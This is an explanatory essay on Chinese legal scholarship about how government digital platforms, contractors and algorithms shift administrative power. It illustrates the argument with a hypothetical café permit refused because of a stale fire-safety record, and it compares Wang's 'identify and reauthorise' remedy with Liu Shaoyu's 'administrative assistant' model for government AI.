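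Now suppose the city's data bureau runs a permit platform that a software company built. The platform collects records from several departments and marks an application ineligible if the address has an unresolved fire safety violation. The district official cannot override the mark. The violation was the previous tenant's, but the official sees only the mark and signs a refusal.

Wang treats administration as the management of information, so in his view a change of medium changes how power works. He quotes the Han dynasty writer Wang Chong, who credited the dynasty's control of its territory to the power of documents. Paper documents moved between offices in a fixed order that showed who was in charge. The law could assign each office an area and a set of tasks, and a supervisor could compare what the office did with what the law allowed.

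Digital systems weaken the match between who holds power by law and who holds it in practice. An agency that holds important data or controls an algorithm gains influence over agencies that don't. Software designers and system operators help shape decisions, though organisation law gives them no role. Part of the record of a decision is in system logs, which are harder for outsiders to check than a signed file.

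Lawyers overlooked this because an older theory, which Wang traces to German textbooks, separates an agency's legal structure from its staff and equipment, which it leaves largely outside organisation law. On that view, the permit platform is office equipment, like a filing cabinet. Wang argues that technology is no longer a purely internal matter once it changes who effectively decides.

His contrast presents paper administration as an ideal type, which makes it look tidier than it was. The "secret laws" he had criticised in 1998 also hid power from outsiders. Digital systems add scale, because one setting can affect every permit application in a city.

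### The data control effect

Wang calls this shift of power the data control effect (数据控制效应). He defines it as the structural and systematic influence of data architecture and algorithmic rules on how power operates inside administrative organisations. This influence comes from concentrating data, setting a platform's rules and controlling who can connect to it, and does not depend on legal authorisation. Wang compares the effect to a water valve, which determines where the water goes and how fast it flows.

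He chose the word "effect" because he is describing what happens in practice. The city data bureau may control permits, but that does not give it a legal right to do so.

Some of this control is direct, because the people who design or run a system decide who has access, how it processes data and which rules it applies. A data centre with no formal power over permits can still hold up a district by delaying its connection to the system or changing the required data fields. Other control is indirect and comes from money and technical resources. Wang cites research on Germany, where municipalities without enough of either lost some of their practical independence as government went digital.

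The effect has three features in his account:

- **It is built into systems.** The café platform applies its fire safety rule before the district official considers the application, so whoever wrote the rule has already shaped the decision.
- **It crosses boundaries.** The data bureau can combine records from several departments and set a common procedure for offices it does not legally supervise.
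- **It is hard to perceive.** The applicant receives an ordinary refusal from the district office, with no sign that a city-level setting produced it. A court or a senior official may also struggle to reconstruct what happened.

### Contractors and the Danish test

Power can pass from government to the companies that build and run its systems. Wang calls this the "power spillover effect". Officials may still write the general policy while the contractor's engineers turn it into working rules. In the café case, suppose the law requires "safe premises". A programmer who decides that any open violation at an address makes the premises unsafe has interpreted the law, perhaps without noticing.

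Wang uses a test from Danish administrative law to judge when outsourcing goes too far, citing a 2018 article by Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and Ayo Næsborg-Andersen. If the programmers cannot in fact assess or decide any legal question during development and operation, the company is only providing a technical service and no public power has been transferred. But if the authority can neither understand nor control how the system reaches decisions about citizens, a contract alone is not enough and the arrangement needs explicit authorisation in law.

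The city would pass this test if its own lawyers had set the fire safety rule, could check how the platform applied it and could order a change. It would fail if the lawyers learned of the rule only when the café owner complained. A harder case is a city that has a contractual right to inspect the code but no staff who can read it. On Wang's account, this city would probably fail too, because he says the authority must really understand the system's functions.

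The Danish test covers transfers to private companies but not transfers within government. The city might fully understand and control the platform while the district office, which signs the refusals, neither understands nor controls it.

Large language models make the test harder to pass. A lawyer can read a rule that blocks applications with open violations, but a language model answers from patterns it learned in training and has no comparable list of rules to inspect. Chinese governments already use such models widely. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 that Chinese companies developed and provincial and local governments deployed. Dong Changqi (2026) of Harbin Institute of Technology describes a shift from technical experiments towards use in governance. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application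 of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the internet regulator (CAC) and the state planning agency (NDRC), do not specify how a government should choose a model.

### Levels of government and departments

Wang describes power moving both up and down the government hierarchy, which he calls the "power convection effect". Traffic cameras, for example, move power upward. They have replaced staffed roadside checkpoints and automatically identify violations and collect evidence, which gives central departments more control. Approval platforms can have a similar effect. Citing Li Chunsheng's 2024 study of an urban management department in one district, Wang describes how higher offices write policies into software that then constrains the offices below.

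Power can also move down, and Wang is concerned that enforcement work may end up with local bodies that have no legal authority to enforce the law. He gives much less evidence for this shift than for centralisation.

Shared data creates what Wang calls the "power intersection effect" between departments at the same level. In one example, a violation record that the fire department collected for its own inspections now blocks a café permit. The data bureau links fire safety and food, though it is responsible for neither. Wang sums up the change with a play on words, in which powers that should be set by law (权责法定) become powers set by data (权责数定).

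He accepts that integration can make enforcement more consistent and help departments work together. But separate departments also correct one another. If the fire and market offices each examined the café, one of them might notice that the tenant had changed. When both rely on the same mistaken entry, they repeat the error.

The café owner would normally sue the district office, because under the Administrative Litigation Law the defendant is the agency that made the decision. But the office did not write the rule or enter the record, and may be unable to change either. The city bureau can say that it only runs the platform, and the company can say that it followed its contract. Wang calls this kind of evasion "digital blame avoidance" (数字避责). Even if the court cancels the refusal, the faulty entry may block the owner's next application.

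### Wang's remedy

Wang proposes to "identify and reauthorise" (识别—再授权). Lawmakers and agencies would find out who holds power in practice, test whether that power is acceptable, and then either authorise it by law or change the system.

For the first step, Wang looks at whether an organisation controls the "critical path", the points in a process that largely determine the result. Neither its official status nor its absence from the final decision settles the question. In an example close to the café case, he describes a platform that has no vote on permits but whose settings determine which applicants reach the next stage. A contractor can also hold power in this sense if it runs a platform over time and controls the key connections and permissions.

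Wang favours more central control where government needs fast responses based on large amounts of data. He wants stricter limits on it, and more room for local judgement, where decisions affect individual rights or involve values. He thinks the limits on the scope, procedure, duration and frequency of data sharing should be tighter when the power is more intrusive. He also wants officials to compare each agency's legal duties with its access to data and its permissions on the platform.

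On these criteria, the city could reasonably run a shared database of fire violations, since storing and displaying records is a standard task. But deciding whether an old violation disqualifies a new café requires knowledge of the premises, so the platform should show the record to the district official, who should make the decision.

If the city wanted to keep the automatic block, Wang would require legislation with specific rules, because the block leaves the district almost no discretion. He would also want internal checks, such as an independent technical review unit. A body that only cleans data or provides technical support could rely on an agency's own rules. Power that fails the test should be returned to the proper office or removed from the system.

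Wang also wants a named person or body to answer for each use of data, algorithm setting and output. Officials would have real-name accounts with permissions that match their legal duties, and the system would log their actions. People affected by a decision would receive an explanation of the algorithm's part in it, a proposal that extends his earlier work on hearings and giving reasons for decisions. Agencies would report each year on their digital powers, and legislatures would review new platforms before launch. Since one person's lawsuit rarely fixes a faulty system, he wants prosecutors to bring public interest cases.

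Wang looks to Germany for ways to share control between levels of government. A 2009 amendment to the German constitution provided a basis for federal and state governments to cooperate on information technology, and a joint council now sets common standards. The two levels of government built shared tax software, but the states kept daily tax administration. Wang wants China to set common standards centrally in the same way and leave local governments room to adapt. He thinks systems for local matters should mainly serve front-line staff, who often find information easy to enter but hard to correct.

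The first step may be the hardest, because if the data control effect is as difficult to see as Wang says, legislators will struggle to find it, and a powerful data bureau has little reason to report itself. Authorisation by law would also reverse established practice. In *数字政府的法治建构* (2022), Yu Lingyun of Tsinghua University describes how central and local governments promoted digitalisation through plans, opinions and work programmes while the technology developed much faster than legal rules.

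Zhang focuses more on the individual decision. Before refusing a permit, an automated system would have to tell the applicant the facts and rules behind the proposed refusal, link to the evidence and let him speak to an official. The café owner could then point out that the violation was not his. This would correct his case sooner than a reform of organisation law, though the blocking rule would still apply to everyone else. Zhang also proposes that only governments or departments at or above the level of a city with districts introduce such systems, and that whoever introduces one take on the duties that come with it, which would make the city responsible in the café case.

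### Flatter hierarchies and data advisers

Wang cites Jin Jian's 2023 article as representative of the view that digital government weakens hierarchy. If district officials can get information directly from a shared platform, they have less need to pass requests through several levels.

Wang replies that the direction in which power shifts depends on the technology and the organisation that adopts it. He also cites Shi Lidong's 2022 work on policing, which found that hierarchy increased in some cases. Higher-level agencies generally build and run the automated systems, so front-line officers have to refer problems up to them. The café official would be in the same position if only the city could correct the fire record.

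Wang's theory is hard to disprove because it allows power to move up, down, sideways or out to contractors, so almost any change seems to fit. He also relies on other people's studies, several of them foreign, rather than measurements of his own. The theory is more useful for deciding what to check in a particular system than for making predictions about digital government in general.

Research on police data staff by Isabelle Fest and colleagues (2023), which Wang acknowledges in a footnote, poses another challenge. In less centralised organisations, the people who operate algorithms may act more like colleagues who give advice than like managers. If the café platform only recommended refusal and the district official regularly decided otherwise, the data bureau would influence decisions but not control them.

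A formal power to override the recommendation would not be enough to show this. In *行政裁量中的技术控制* (2022), Liu Xing of Southeast University warns that officials can come to depend on digital tools meant to assist them. Wang's first step can allow for such dependence because he looks at practical influence, but he sets no threshold for when advice becomes control. One check would be to count how often officials reject the platform's recommendation and record what happens to them when they do.

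### Liu Shaoyu's administrative assistant

In *论数字政府中人工智能的法律地位与规范体系* (2025), Liu Shaoyu of Zhejiang University proposes that the law treat government AI as an "administrative assistant" (行政助手). He takes the framework from the law on privatising public tasks. An assistant helps an agency do its work, as a towing company does when the police hire it to remove a car. The agency can delegate the work but keeps its public law duties.

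Liu thinks the category suits AI because an assistant can have some independence, as increasingly advanced systems do. The state remains responsible for ensuring that they work lawfully and effectively. He wants China's future AI legislation to treat government use separately from private use, with express rules on transparency, fairness and human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared.

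Liu's approach is simpler for the café owner than Wang's. The government must answer for the platform it used, so he does not have to work out whether the city, the district or the company caused the mistake. But the state is made up of many offices, and Liu's principle does not by itself settle whether the city or the district must correct the record, or who should have controlled the blocking rule. Wang's method addresses those questions.

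The word "assistant" also fits the café platform poorly. An assistant works under the direction of the agency it helps, while this platform restricts what the district official can do. It may assist the city while, in practice, supervising the district. Qi Yanping's *The Digitization of Jurisprudence of Administrative Rule of Law* (2025) raises a further difficulty for any theory that gives software a legal role. Qi accepts less face-to-face administration as part of a move towards more objective enforcement, but insists that legal responsibility must rest on human free will. Calling the software an assistant therefore cannot make it legally responsible for the refusal.

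Wang's article does not discuss Liu's proposal, but the two are compatible. The café owner could bring his claim against the district office that refused him, without first investigating the software. The government would then use Wang's records to find out who set the rule and who entered the violation, and require the city to correct the platform. The district or the court would need the power to make the city act.
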